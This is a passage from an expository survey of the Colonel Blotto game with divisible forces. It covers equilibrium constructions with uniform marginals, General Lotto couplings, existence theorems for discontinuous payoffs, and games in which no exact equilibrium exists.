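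The hard part is finding the strategies, since a mixed strategy is now a probability distribution over all the ways of cutting up a force. As with indivisible soldiers, it helps that payoffs depend only on the marginals. If the opponent's force on battlefield $i$ is a random amount $Y_i$, a player who sends $s$ there expects to win the fraction

$$P(Y_i < s) + \tfrac12 P(Y_i = s)$$

of its value, and the expected total is the sum over the battlefields.

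So one can look for the marginals first, choosing them so that no allocation earns too much against them, and then look for a coupling that spends exactly the budget in every draw. Roberson's doctoral dissertation, *The Colonel Blotto game with applications*, follows this order. Roberson and Kvasov (2010) point out in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* that the coupling enters a player's problem only as a constraint. Two couplings of the same marginals earn the same against every opponent, so any coupling that meets the budget works.

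### Three equal battlefields

Take Borel's setting again, with a force of 1 for each player and three battlefields worth $\tfrac13$ each. Without randomising, this game has no equilibrium. Now let a player randomise so that the force on each battlefield is uniform on $[0, \tfrac23]$. An opponent who sends $y_i$ to a battlefield wins it with probability $\tfrac32 y_i$, or with certainty if $y_i$ is above $\tfrac23$, so the opponent's expected payoff is

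$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} \tfrac13 \min\left(\tfrac32 y_i,\, 1\right) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{3} \tfrac12 y_i \;=\; \tfrac12.$$

Ties have probability zero, so the tie rule doesn't matter. If the marginals can be coupled, either player can hold the other to half the total this way, so the value is $\tfrac12$.

The marginals are uniform so that each extra bit of force adds the same amount to the opponent's chance of winning a battlefield, whichever battlefield it is placed on. If extra force helped more on one battlefield than another, the opponent would move force there. The upper limit is $\tfrac23$ because the budget requires the three forces to average $\tfrac13$ each.

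A simple coupling makes each of the three forces uniform on $[0,\tfrac23]$ while keeping their total at 1. The player draws $t$ uniformly from $[0,\tfrac23]$ and sends it to the first battlefield, then tosses a coin to decide which of the other two gets $\tfrac23 - \tfrac t2$ and which gets $\tfrac13 - \tfrac t2$. A general construction by Bichler and Ghosh reduces to this coupling in this case. Drawing the three forces independently doesn't work, because their total could be anything from 0 to 2. Drawing two and sending the remainder to the third battlefield doesn't work either, since two draws of 0.6 would leave $-0.2$.

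The three amounts always add up to 1. For example, $t = \tfrac13$ gives $\tfrac13$, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac16$. The larger of the two remaining amounts is uniform on $[\tfrac13, \tfrac23]$ and the smaller is uniform on $[0,\tfrac13]$, so after the coin toss each battlefield's force is uniform on $[0,\tfrac23]$. If both players use this strategy, they are in equilibrium.

Borel and the mathematician Jean Ville published the oldest solution in 1938. In an equilateral triangle of height 1, the distances from any inside point to the three sides add up to 1, so each point represents an allocation. The largest circle that fits inside the triangle has radius $\tfrac13$. As Gross and Wagner describe the strategy, the player places a hemisphere over this circle, picks a point uniformly at random on its surface, and drops the point straight down into the circle. The distances from where it lands to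 the three sides are the forces to send to the three battlefields.

This gives the right marginals because of a fact about spheres that goes back to Archimedes: parallel planes that are equally far apart cut off equal areas of the surface. Measured in any horizontal direction, the position of the random point is therefore uniform across the width of the disk. The disk touches each side of the triangle and has diameter $\tfrac23$, so the distance to each side is uniform on $[0,\tfrac23]$. In a formula, the player draws $U$ uniformly from $[0,1]$ and an angle $\theta$ uniformly from the full circle, and sends

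$$x_i = \tfrac13\left(1 + \sqrt{1-U^2}\,\cos\left(\theta + \tfrac{2\pi i}{3}\right)\right), \qquad i = 1,2,3.$$

The three cosines always add up to zero, so the forces add up to 1. With $U = 0.6$ and $\theta = 0$, the allocation is $(0.2, 0.2, 0.6)$.

According to Kovenock and Roberson's survey *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (2010), Borel and Ville's players wanted to win a majority of the three battlefields. With equal forces, this is equivalent to maximizing the expected number of battlefields won. Ties aside, each player wins either one battlefield or two, so the expected number won is 1 plus the probability of winning a majority.

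### Gross and Wagner's solutions

In their 1950 memorandum, Gross and Wagner solved the game in three cases: three battlefields of any values with equal forces, any number of equally valuable battlefields with equal forces, and two battlefields with any values and any forces.

For three unequal battlefields, they replace the equilateral triangle with one whose sides are proportional to the values. Let the values add up to 1, and scale the triangle so that the sides are $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. A point inside the triangle cuts it into three smaller triangles, one on each side, and the player divides the force in proportion to their areas. If $h_i$ is the distance from the point to side $i$ and $r$ is the radius of the inscribed circle, the area on side $i$ is $\tfrac12 v_i h_i$ and the whole area is $\tfrac12 r$. So

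$$x_i = \frac{v_i h_i}{r}.$$

The hemisphere makes $h_i$ uniform on $[0,2r]$, so $x_i$ is uniform on $[0, 2v_i]$. An opponent who sends $y_i$ to battlefield $i$ then expects to win at most $v_i \cdot \tfrac{y_i}{2v_i} = \tfrac{y_i}{2}$ there, and at most $\tfrac12$ in total, as before.

If one battlefield is worth at least half the total, the values cannot be the sides of a proper triangle, and each player should send everything to that battlefield. An opponent who does the same ties everywhere, and one who does not loses at least half the total value. This argument works for any number of battlefields, so a contest between equal forces has an equilibrium without randomising whenever one battlefield is worth at least half the total.

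With $n$ equal battlefields, a regular $n$-sided polygon replaces the triangle. The distances from a point inside the polygon to its sides also have a constant sum, so each battlefield's force is uniform on $[0,\tfrac2n]$.

There are many other solutions. For three equal battlefields, Gross and Wagner give one that uses the regular hexagon whose corners are $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13,0)$ and its rearrangements, with a probability density that rises linearly from zero at the centre to the edge. This strategy also has uniform marginals, and so does one that picks at random among six hexagons a third as wide, placed in the corners of the original. Each hexagon can be replaced by six smaller ones indefinitely, and each step multiplies the total area by $\tfrac23$, so an optimal strategy can avoid almost all allocations. Weinstein, in *Two Notes on the Blotto Game*, found one that uses only a one-dimensional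 set of allocations. The coin-toss strategy does too, since its allocations lie on two line segments.

Gross and Wagner believed that every optimal strategy for three equal battlefields and equal forces has uniform marginals, but could not show it. Roberson proved it in 2006 as part of a more general theorem.

The solution for two battlefields looks quite different. Suppose the battlefields are worth $\tfrac12$ each and the forces are 1 and $\tfrac34$. The stronger player sends $\tfrac18$, $\tfrac38$, $\tfrac58$ or $\tfrac78$ to the first battlefield with equal probability, and the rest to the second. This player wins both battlefields if their force on the first exceeds the opponent's by more than 0 and less than $\tfrac14$, because the rest of their force is then also the larger one on the second. Otherwise, ties aside, the players win one battlefield each. Whatever the opponent does, exactly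 one of the four amounts wins both battlefields, or else two of them win one battlefield and tie on the other, which is worth the same on average. The stronger player therefore expects

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac58.$$

The weaker player can limit the stronger player to this by sending 0, $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac12$ or $\tfrac34$ to the first battlefield with equal probability, because any allocation by the stronger player wins both battlefields against at most one of these.

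In general, if the forces are 1 and $b < 1$, let $m$ be $1/(1-b)$ rounded down. With two equal battlefields, the stronger player's share is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2m}$, which is $\tfrac23$ for forces of 1 and $\tfrac23$. The share changes in jumps as $b$ changes, and is the same for every $b$ from $\tfrac23$ to just below $\tfrac34$. Both players randomise over finitely many allocations even though their forces are divisible. These allocations are equally likely if the battlefields have equal values. If the values differ, the probabilities form a geometric progression whose ratio is the ratio of the values.

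### Unequal forces on equal battlefields

More than half a century passed before Roberson solved the game for three or more equally valuable battlefields and unequal forces. Let the maximiser have a force of 1 and the minimiser a force of $b \le 1$, and let each of the $n$ battlefields be worth $\tfrac1n$.

Kovenock and Roberson's survey restates the 2006 theorem for $\tfrac2n < b \le 1$. The stronger player's force on each battlefield is uniform on $[0,\tfrac2n]$. The weaker player leaves each battlefield empty with probability $1-b$, and otherwise sends an amount uniform on the same interval. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if and only if it has these marginals and respects both budgets. The stronger player's share of the total value is $1 - \tfrac b2$ and the weaker player's is $\tfrac b2$. Kovenock and Roberson compare the weaker player's strategy to guerrilla warfare, because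 the weaker player abandons a random set of battlefields to compete on the others.

These marginals include forces of up to $\tfrac2n$ on one battlefield, which the weaker player cannot afford if $b$ is smaller than that. For $\tfrac1{n-1} \le b \le \tfrac2n$, the weaker player in Roberson's solution leaves each battlefield empty with probability $1-\tfrac2n$ and otherwise sends an amount that is uniform on $[0,b]$. One way to do this is to pick two battlefields at random and cut the whole force between them at a uniformly random point. If the stronger player sends $x_i$ to battlefield $i$, their expected total is then at most

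$$\sum_{i=1}^n \frac1n\left(1 - \frac2n + \frac2n\cdot\frac{x_i}{b}\right) = 1 - \frac2n + \frac{2}{n^2 b},$$

so the weaker player gets at least $\tfrac2n - \tfrac{2}{n^2b}$.

The stronger player can hold the weaker one to this amount. For example, with four battlefields and forces of 1 and 0.4, the weaker player's share is $0.5 - 0.3125 = 0.1875$. The stronger player sends 0.4 to one battlefield chosen at random and divides the remaining 0.6 over the other three with a scaled-down version of the disk strategy, so that the force on each of those three is uniform on $[0, 0.4]$. A weaker player who sends $y < 0.4$ to a battlefield wins it with probability $\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac{y}{0.4}$. Each battlefield is worth $\tfrac14$, so the expected gain is $0.46875y$, which adds up to 0.1875 over a total force of 0.4. This requires the stronger player to win ties at 0.4, as they do under Roberson's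 tie rule. If ties were split, the weaker player could get 0.21875 by sending everything to one battlefield.

*Errata* (Roberson, 2010) corrected the original article by placing the boundary case $b = \tfrac2n$ in this lower range and stating that the stronger player's equilibrium marginals need not be unique there. The equilibrium payoffs are still unique.

If $b$ lies between $\tfrac1n$ and $\tfrac1{n-1}$, the stronger player can match the weaker player's entire force on all battlefields but one, leaving $1-(n-1)b$ for the last, a positive amount less than $b$. The 2006 article also solved this range, and Roberson and Kvasov use a tie rule that also awards ties at this leftover amount to the weaker player. If $b$ is below $\tfrac1n$, the game is trivial, because the stronger player can win every battlefield by sending $\tfrac1n$ to each. At exactly $b = \tfrac1n$, this works only if the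 stronger player wins ties. With ten battlefields, the ranges meet at $\tfrac15$, $\tfrac19$ and $\tfrac1{10}$ of the stronger player's force.

### Unequal battlefields and the General Lotto game

When battlefields have different values, the marginals come from the General Lotto game, which Hart used for indivisible soldiers. In that game, a player has to meet the budget only on average across draws, so the marginals don't need to be coupled and are a complete solution.

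Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, explain why the marginals are again uniform. A player whose budget only has to hold on average behaves as if each unit of force reduced the payoff by $\lambda$. If the opponent's force on a battlefield worth $v_i$ has the cumulative distribution $F_i$, sending $x$ there gives a net payoff of $v_iF_i(x) - \lambda x$. The player will randomise over a range of amounts only if they are all equally good, so $F_i$ must rise linearly across that range, with slope $\tfrac{\lambda}{v_i}$. The opponent's force is therefore uniformly distributed over an interval whose length is proportional to the value of the battlefield.

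Let the values add up to 1, and let the maximiser's force be 1 and the minimiser's $b \le 1$. The equilibrium marginals, which are unique, are

$$X_i \text{ uniform on } [0, 2v_i], \qquad Y_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } 1-b,\\ \text{uniform on } [0,2v_i] & \text{with probability } b.\end{cases}$$

The maximiser's total force averages $\sum_i v_i = 1$ and the minimiser's averages $b\sum_i v_i = b$, as the budgets require. When the battlefields are equal, these marginals are the same as Roberson's for $b > \tfrac2n$.

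Suppose that both players can couple these marginals so that every draw respects the budget. Against the maximiser's marginals, an allocation $y$ of the minimiser earns

$$\sum_i v_i \min\left(\frac{y_i}{2v_i},\,1\right) \le \frac12\sum_i y_i = \frac b2,$$

which leaves the maximiser at least $1-\tfrac b2$. Against the minimiser's marginals, sending $x_i$ between 0 and $2v_i$ wins battlefield $i$ with probability $(1-b) + b\,\tfrac{x_i}{2v_i}$. An allocation $x$ of the maximiser therefore earns at most

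$$\sum_i \left((1-b)v_i + \frac b2 x_i\right) = 1-b+\frac b2 = 1 - \frac b2.$$

Two cases need a separate check, and both stay below the bound. If the maximiser sends nothing to a battlefield, it can only tie when the minimiser also sends nothing, which earns it half of $(1-b)v_i$. If it sends more than $2v_i$, it wins the battlefield, but $v_i$ is less than the formula gives for that much force. The maximiser can guarantee $1-\tfrac b2$ and the minimiser can hold it to that, so the value of the game is $1-\tfrac b2$, and the minimiser expects $\tfrac b2$. The proof needs a coupling to exist, but any coupling will do.

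Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic (2022), in *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings*, found exactly when it does. Both players can couple their marginals if and only if

$$\max_i v_i \le \frac b2.$$

The condition is necessary because if some $2v_i$ were greater than $b$, the minimiser would sometimes have to send more than their whole force to one battlefield. It is less obvious that the condition is also sufficient, since marginals can have the right average total even when no joint distribution gives that total in every draw. Perchet and colleagues give the example of three variables that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their average total is $\tfrac32$, but the total in any draw is a whole number.

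A Blotto player's total allocation must equal the budget in every draw, because it never exceeds the budget and equals it on average. Perchet and colleagues therefore adapted a result from probability theory on when random variables can have a constant sum. Variables that are either zero or uniform on an interval starting at zero can do so unless the largest possible value of one variable exceeds the required total. The maximiser's marginals can thus be combined into a strategy that meets the budget whenever $2v_i \le 1$ for every battlefield, and the minimiser's whenever $2v_i \le b$, the stricter condition.

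When the battlefields are equal, the condition becomes $b \ge \tfrac2n$. When the forces are equal, it requires that no battlefield be worth more than half the total. For three battlefields, this means that the values form a triangle, possibly a flattened one. If one battlefield is worth more than half, it is an equilibrium for both players to send everything there, so every game between equal forces has an equilibrium. With battlefields worth 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the condition holds as long as the weaker player has at least 80% of the stronger player's force. At exactly 80%, the stronger player's expected payoff is 0.6.

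The argument requires the players to agree on what each battlefield is worth. If they disagree, the game is no longer zero-sum and the payoffs may depend on which equilibrium they play. Kovenock and Roberson's 2015 paper has an example of a General Lotto game with equal forces and five equilibria with different payoffs. In one, each player gets 0.82 of the total value by their own valuation, and in another, one player gets 0.93 and the other 0.54.

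To play an optimal strategy, a player must draw allocations from the coupling. Perchet and colleagues' algorithm does this approximately, by replacing the continuous amounts with a grid. Bichler and Ghosh later found an exact method, whose running time is proportional to the number of battlefields. It first chooses at random which battlefields to leave empty, while keeping the average force used fixed, until at most one is undecided. It then pools the others into at most three groups, draws the remaining four or fewer amounts from an explicit coupling, and splits each group's force in proportion to the battlefields' values. The method assumes exact arithmetic with real numbers, so Bichler and Ghosh also give a version for computers with finite precision, which finds approximate equilibria.

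### When the marginals do not fit together

If some battlefield is worth more than $\tfrac b2$, the weaker player cannot play the General Lotto marginals. The stronger player still can, as long as no battlefield is worth more than half the total, and this guarantees them a share of at least $1 - \tfrac b2$. The weaker player therefore gets at most $\tfrac b2$, their share in the General Lotto game. With four equal battlefields and forces of 1 and 0.4, for example, the weaker player's share is 0.1875, compared with 0.2 in the General Lotto game.

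Perchet and colleagues left open whether other equilibrium strategies of the General Lotto game could be coupled in such lopsided games. They cannot if the players agree on the values, because the General Lotto marginals are unique. An equilibrium of the Blotto game must then have different marginals, and these are known only for two battlefields, for equal forces, and for Roberson's equal battlefields with a suitable tie rule. According to Kovenock and Roberson's survey, Roberson's 2006 theorem extends to unequal battlefields if at least three battlefields share each value, but only when the forces are not too unequal.

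No formula is known for the remaining games, such as one with battlefields worth 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and forces of 1 and 0.7. Bichler and Ghosh's approximation scheme can compute strategies for them that are as close to equilibrium as one likes, but it cannot settle whether an exact equilibrium exists unless it finds one. Perchet and colleagues appeal to a general existence theorem for games with discontinuous payoffs, but Bichler and Ghosh object that the theorem's conditions can fail in Blotto games.

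## Do general theorems guarantee an equilibrium when soldiers are divisible?

The equilibria described so far for divisible forces are known because someone constructed them. A general theorem could guarantee an equilibrium even in games that nobody has solved, as von Neumann's does for indivisible soldiers. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if each player's set of pure strategies is compact and the payoffs are continuous. A set is compact if every sequence of its members has a subsequence that converges to a member. The allocations of a divisible force form a compact set, because the amounts stay between zero and the budget and the limit of any convergent sequence of allocations is itself an allocation. But winner-takes-all payoffs are not continuous, so Glicksberg's theorem does not apply to them.

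### Where the proof needs continuity

One way to prove Glicksberg's theorem for zero-sum games is to approximate the game with finite ones. In the $k$-th finite game, each player chooses from a finite list of allocations, and the lists grow with $k$ so that every allocation eventually has a listed one arbitrarily close to it. Von Neumann's theorem gives the $k$-th game an equilibrium $(\sigma_k, \tau_k)$ with value $V_k$.

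Mixed strategies over a compact set are themselves compact in a suitable sense. A sequence of distributions converges if the expected value of every continuous function converges, and every sequence has a subsequence that does this. So we can pick a subsequence along which $\sigma_k$, $\tau_k$ and $V_k$ converge to some $\sigma$, $\tau$ and $V$. Now take any allocation $x$ of the maximiser and listed allocations $x_k$ that approach it. No listed allocation earns more than the value in the finite game, so

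$$u(x_k, \tau_k) \le V_k.$$

If $u$ is continuous, the left-hand side converges to $u(x,\tau)$, so $x$ earns at most $V$ against $\tau$. By the same argument for the minimiser, $\sigma$ guarantees $V$, so $(\sigma, \tau)$ is an equilibrium of the infinite game.

The last step fails under the winner-takes-all rule, as an example from Bichler and Ghosh shows. Two battlefields are worth $\tfrac12$ each, and the maximiser has a force of 1 against the minimiser's $\tfrac13$. If the minimiser sends $(\tfrac13, 0)$ and the maximiser sends $(\tfrac13 + t, \tfrac23 - t)$ for small $t > 0$, the maximiser wins both battlefields and earns 1. As $t$ shrinks to zero, the maximiser's allocation approaches $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$, which only ties on the first battlefield and earns $\tfrac34$, so the payoffs do not converge to the payoff at the limit.

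### Smooth payoffs restore existence

Glicksberg's theorem does apply if a small numerical advantage brings only a small gain. Mazur (2017), in *A Partial Solution to Continuous Blotto*, studied such games on two battlefields, arguing that one extra soldier does not guarantee victory. If the maximiser has $z$ more units than the minimiser on a battlefield, the payoff there is $r(z)$, where $r$ is a polynomial. This payoff can represent the probability or the degree of victory.

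An equilibrium exists by Glicksberg's theorem, and Mazur showed that if $r$ has degree $N$, there is one in which each player uses at most $N+2$ allocations. Let $x$ and $y$ be the forces that the players send to the first battlefield. The payoff is a polynomial in $x$ and $y$, so its expected value depends on the maximiser's strategy only through the averages of $x, x^2, \dots, x^N$. These averages represent a mixed strategy as a point in a finite-dimensional space, and that point is a weighted average of the points that represent single allocations. By a theorem of Constantin Carathéodory, any such average in $d$ dimensions is also a weighted average of at most $d+1$ of the points. Mazur counted the total probability as one more dimension, so $d = N+1$ and the bound is $N+2$.

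For example, let $r(z) = z^3$ and give the players forces of 3 and 1. If $s$ and $t$ are the amounts by which the players depart from an even split on the first battlefield, the maximiser's payoff is

$$(1+s-t)^3 + (1-s+t)^3 = 2 + 6(s-t)^2.$$

The maximiser wants the two departures to differ as much as possible, and the minimiser wants them to match. In equilibrium, the maximiser sends all 3 units to one battlefield, chosen by a coin toss, while the minimiser splits the single unit evenly. The value is 15.5. The maximiser uses two allocations and the minimiser uses one, well below the bound of five.

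A steep but continuous payoff function can closely approximate the winner-takes-all rule, and each game with such a payoff has an equilibrium. However, the limit of these equilibria may not be an equilibrium of the winner-takes-all game, because its payoffs jump at ties. Theorems for discontinuous payoffs restrict the jumps to rule this out.

### Theorems for payoffs that jump

In 1986 the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin published the best-known early theorem, which covers payoffs that jump only along well-behaved curves. Barelli, Govindan and Wilson (2013), in *Competition for a Majority*, note that the theorem allows only one-dimensional strategies. An allocation over two battlefields is one-dimensional, since the force on one determines the force on the other, but an allocation over three is two-dimensional.

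A game with two battlefields can also fail Dasgupta and Maskin's conditions. Philip Reny showed in 1999 that these conditions imply payoff security, which means that each player, starting from any pair of strategies, can guarantee almost their current payoff even if the opponent changes strategy slightly. In the example with forces of 1 and $\tfrac13$, the minimiser gets $\tfrac14$ from $(\tfrac13,0)$ against $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$. If the maximiser changes to $(\tfrac13+t, \tfrac23-t)$ for a small $t>0$, both amounts exceed the minimiser's entire force, so no strategy gives the minimiser anything. The game is therefore not payoff secure.

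Reny's own theorem needs a weaker condition, better-reply security. Suppose a sequence of strategy pairs converges to a pair that is not an equilibrium, and the payoffs along the sequence also converge. Better-reply security requires that some player has a strategy that guarantees them a payoff strictly above their limiting payoff, against every opposing strategy close enough to the opponent's limiting strategy. The mixed-strategy version of the theorem requires the same condition when players can randomise.

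The same example violates better-reply security. The pair $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ and $(\tfrac13,0)$ is not an equilibrium, because the maximiser would gain by sending slightly more to the first battlefield. Along the sequence, the maximiser's payoff is 1 and the minimiser's is 0. The maximiser cannot get more than 1, and the minimiser cannot guarantee more than 0 when the maximiser has such allocations nearby. The example also violates the condition in the political scientist John Duggan's theorem for zero-sum games, because that condition implies better-reply security, according to Barelli and colleagues.

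Perchet and colleagues used Reny's theorem to argue that an equilibrium exists, and Enric Boix-Adserà and co-authors used Dasgupta and Maskin's in a paper on Blotto games with many players. Bichler and Ghosh's example shows that neither theorem applies directly when ties are split equally. The game in the example still has an equilibrium, because the maximiser can send $\tfrac12$ to each battlefield and win both whatever the minimiser does. The example therefore undermines the argument for existence but doesn't show that an equilibrium can fail to exist.

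### A theorem for majority contests

Barelli and colleagues (*Econometrica*, 2014) treat Blotto games directly, but their main results are for a different objective. Each player wants to win battlefields worth more than half the total, as a candidate in an election might. The winner gets $+1$ and the loser $-1$, whatever the margin.

Their general theorem uses a condition called payoff approachability. For any allocation of a player and any mixed strategy of the opponent, the player must be able to earn at least as much, or come as close to that as they like, with allocations arbitrarily near the original that tie with probability zero. So no player depends on a favourable tie that a small change in allocation would destroy. If the condition holds for both players under some tie rule, the game has an equilibrium under that rule. Changing the tie rule leaves the value the same, although the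 new game may have only approximate equilibria.

Majority contests do not satisfy this condition when a coin toss decides each tied battlefield. Suppose there are three equal battlefields and the forces are 1.2 and 1. The weaker player sends $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and the stronger sends $(0.2, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The weaker player must win both tied battlefields to win the contest, which happens with probability $\tfrac14$. If the weaker player changes its allocation slightly to avoid ties, it loses at least one of those battlefields and therefore the contest.

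Barelli and colleagues therefore use another tie rule. Roughly, a player loses outright if they would still lose after moving a little force from the least valuable tied battlefield where they have troops to all the others. Otherwise, a contest that depends on ties is a draw. In the example, the stronger player wins under this rule, as they also would after any small movement by the weaker player.

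With this rule, they prove that a majority contest has an equilibrium for forces of any size, provided that each battlefield is worth less than half the total and no group of battlefields is worth exactly half. A modified rule covers battlefields of equal value, including an even number of them. According to Barelli and colleagues, the only earlier existence result for majority contests was Duggan's, which covers equal forces and battlefields of equal value, with ties decided by coin toss.

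When battlefields are equal, there is also an equilibrium in which ties have probability zero, as long as the stronger force is not too large. With three battlefields, it must be less than $\tfrac32$ times the weaker force. Above that ratio, the stronger player can guarantee a win by dividing its force equally among the battlefields.

When the stronger player has exactly $\tfrac32$ times the weaker player's force and a coin toss settles each tie, there is no equilibrium. The stronger player can make the probability of victory as close to 1 as they like but cannot reach it. If the forces are $\tfrac32$ and 1, the two smallest amounts in any allocation by the stronger player add up to at most 1, so the weaker player can match or beat both. Barelli and colleagues show that against any mixed strategy of the stronger player, the weaker player has an allocation that wins with positive probability.

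They also remark, without proof, that their existence results carry over to the sum objective, with a coin toss for each tie, and that the proofs become simpler. Payoff approachability holds when forces are equal and no battlefield is worth more than half the total, but it can fail for the weaker player when forces are unequal. For example, with three equal battlefields and forces of 1 and $\tfrac12$, the weaker player's allocation $(\tfrac12, 0, 0)$ against $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ ties on one battlefield and earns $\tfrac16$ on average. Because the whole force is already on the first battlefield, any slightly different allocation sends less than $\tfrac12$ there and only a little to the others, so it earns nothing.

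### The two values are equal for any forces

For the sum objective with ties split equally, Bichler and Ghosh prove that the max-min and min-max values are equal for any forces and battlefield values. Their proof covers games with at least two battlefields and unequal forces. The other cases need no separate proof, because games with equal forces have exact equilibria by construction, and with one battlefield both players send everything there. Let the maximiser have the stronger force, 1, and the minimiser a force $b < 1$.

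The idea is to replace the maximiser's strategies with nearby ones that almost never tie. A mixed strategy is called smooth here if, on each battlefield, every single amount has probability zero. Bichler and Ghosh show that against any fixed strategy of the minimiser, the maximiser can do as well with smooth strategies as with any others, up to an arbitrarily small loss.

Suppose an allocation sends troops to at least two battlefields. For a small $\delta$, the maximiser first sends a random amount between $\delta^2$ and $2\delta^2$ to each empty battlefield, taking the total equally from the occupied ones. The maximiser then draws a random number $V_i$ between $-1$ and 1 for each originally occupied battlefield and adds $\delta(V_i - \bar V)$ to the force there, where $\bar V$ is the average of the $V_i$. These changes sum to zero, so the total force stays at 1. For example, suppose $\delta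 = 0.1$ and the allocation is $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$. If the third battlefield receives 0.014 and the random numbers for the others are 0.5 and $-0.3$, the new allocation is $(0.633, 0.353, 0.014)$.

As $\delta$ shrinks, these changes cost the maximiser nothing:

- On a battlefield where both players had sent the same positive amount, the maximiser now wins with a probability that approaches $\tfrac12$, which is worth as much as splitting the tie.
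- If neither player had sent anything, the maximiser now wins instead of tying.
- On every other battlefield, the winner stays the same once $\delta$ is small enough.

The remaining case is an allocation that puts the whole force of 1 on one battlefield. Because $b<1$, the maximiser can move a tiny amount elsewhere, keep more than $b$ on that battlefield, and still win it. The proof uses $b<1$ only here. The weaker player cannot do the same, because with all of $b$ on one battlefield they may be tied there, and moving anything away would turn the tie into a loss.

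Against a smooth strategy $\sigma$, a tie has probability zero whatever the minimiser does, so the expected payoff is continuous in the minimiser's allocation and in the minimiser's mixed strategy $\tau$. The minimax theorem of Hellmuth Kneser and Ky Fan applies to two convex sets of strategies when the minimiser's set is compact and the payoff is linear in each player's strategy and continuous in the minimiser's. A weaker kind of continuity would be enough. The theorem has no compactness or continuity condition for the maximiser. This is essential here because a sequence of smooth strategies can converge to a single fixed allocation, which is not smooth.

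Let $S$ be the set of smooth strategies. Then

$$\inf_\tau \sup_\sigma u(\sigma,\tau) = \inf_\tau \sup_{\sigma \in S} u(\sigma,\tau) = \sup_{\sigma \in S} \inf_\tau u(\sigma,\tau) \le \sup_\sigma \inf_\tau u(\sigma,\tau).$$

The first equality comes from the random adjustments and the second from the Kneser–Fan theorem. The final inequality holds because the maximiser has at least as much choice when all strategies are available. So the min-max value is at most the max-min value, and since it is also never less than the max-min value, the two are equal.

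Every such game therefore has approximate equilibria for every positive error. Because of the equality, Bichler and Ghosh's algorithm can also compute each player's strategy separately, by looking for one that keeps the opponent's best possible payoff close to its minimum.

The weaker player also has a strategy that attains the value exactly. The ceiling $c(\tau)$ is the supremum over smooth strategies of payoffs that are continuous in $\tau$, so the ceiling of a limit is never higher than the limit of the ceilings. Any sequence of the minimiser's strategies whose ceilings approach the infimum therefore has a subsequence that converges to a strategy attaining it. Barelli and colleagues state the general rule that if payoff approachability holds for one player, the game has a value and the other player has an optimal strategy. Bichler and Ghosh check that the condition holds for the stronger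 player.

### An exact equilibrium can be missing

An exact equilibrium exists only if the stronger player can attain the value too. This is impossible, for example, with three battlefields worth $\tfrac13$ each, forces of 1 and $\tfrac12$, and ties split equally.

As in Roberson's solution, the weaker player can pick two battlefields at random and split the whole force between them at a uniformly random point. This limits the stronger player to $\tfrac79$, and they earn exactly that if they send something to every battlefield and at most $\tfrac12$ to each. Any other allocation earns less, because the stronger player can at best tie on a battlefield they leave empty, and anything above $\tfrac12$ on one battlefield is wasted.

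The stronger player can get close to $\tfrac79$ by sending $\tfrac12 + s$ to a random battlefield, for some small $s$, and cutting the rest between the other two at a uniformly random point. The weaker player cannot win the battlefield with $\tfrac12+s$, and wins at most

$$\frac{2/9}{1-2s}$$

in total. With $s = 0.01$, the stronger player is guaranteed about 0.773, compared with a value of about 0.778. At $s=0$, the guarantee drops to $\tfrac{13}{18} \approx 0.722$. A weaker player who sends everything to a random battlefield now wins it with probability $\tfrac23$ and ties with probability $\tfrac13$, which is worth $\tfrac5{18}$ instead of $\tfrac4{18}$.

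No other strategy attains $\tfrac79$ either. Such a strategy would have to earn exactly $\tfrac79$ against the weaker player's random cut, so it would always send something to every battlefield and never more than $\tfrac12$ to any. At most one battlefield could then receive exactly $\tfrac12$, because two would leave nothing for the third. A weaker player who sends everything to a random battlefield would therefore win it with probability at least $\tfrac23$ and otherwise tie. This earns the weaker player at least $\tfrac5{18}$ on average and leaves the stronger player at most $\tfrac{13}{18}$, which is less than $\tfrac79$. So no strategy of the stronger player guarantees $\tfrac79$, and the game has no Nash equilibrium.

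Under Roberson's tie rule, by contrast, the strategy with $s=0$ guarantees $\tfrac79$ and an equilibrium exists.

The same thing happens on $n \ge 3$ equal battlefields whenever the weaker force $b$ is at least $\tfrac1{n-1}$ and less than $\tfrac2n$. Suppose the stronger player had an optimal strategy, and that they also shuffled the battlefields at random, which does not lower its guarantee. The weaker player's optimal strategy cuts the force between two random battlefields, so almost every cut must earn the same, including cuts that put nearly everything on one side. This is possible only if the stronger player sends exactly $b$ to each battlefield with probability

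$$\frac{2}{nb} - 1,$$

which is positive when $b < \tfrac2n$. By sending the whole force to one battlefield, the weaker player would then tie in those cases, where the nearly lopsided cuts lose, and would earn more than the value allows.

These games contradict the remark by Barelli and colleagues that existence carries over to the sum objective with coin tosses. The value of the game can also depend on the tie rule. With three equal battlefields and forces of 1 and $\tfrac13$, a stronger player who wins ties can win everything by sending $\tfrac13$ to each battlefield. If ties are split, the weaker player can earn at least $\tfrac19$ of the total value on average by sending everything to a random battlefield. The stronger player either sends exactly $\tfrac13$ to all three, so the weaker player ties one, or sends less than $\tfrac13$ to at least one, which the weaker player picks with probability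 at least $\tfrac13$.

With a stronger force of 1, a weaker force of $b$ and ties split equally, the cases that have an answer are:

| Game | Exact equilibrium? |
|---|---|
| Equal forces, any values | Yes |
| One or two battlefields, any forces | Yes |
| No battlefield worth more than $b/2$ of the total | Yes |
| $n$ battlefields, $b < \tfrac1n$ | Yes: the stronger player sends $\tfrac1n$ to each and wins them all |
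| $n \ge 3$ equal battlefields, $\tfrac1{n-1} \le b < \tfrac2n$ | No |

For other combinations, such as battlefields worth 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 with forces of 1 and 0.7, the game has a value, the weaker player has a strategy that guarantees it, and approximate equilibria exist for every positive error. It is not known whether the stronger player also has a strategy that guarantees the value.

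## Can a Blotto game with divisible soldiers have no value?

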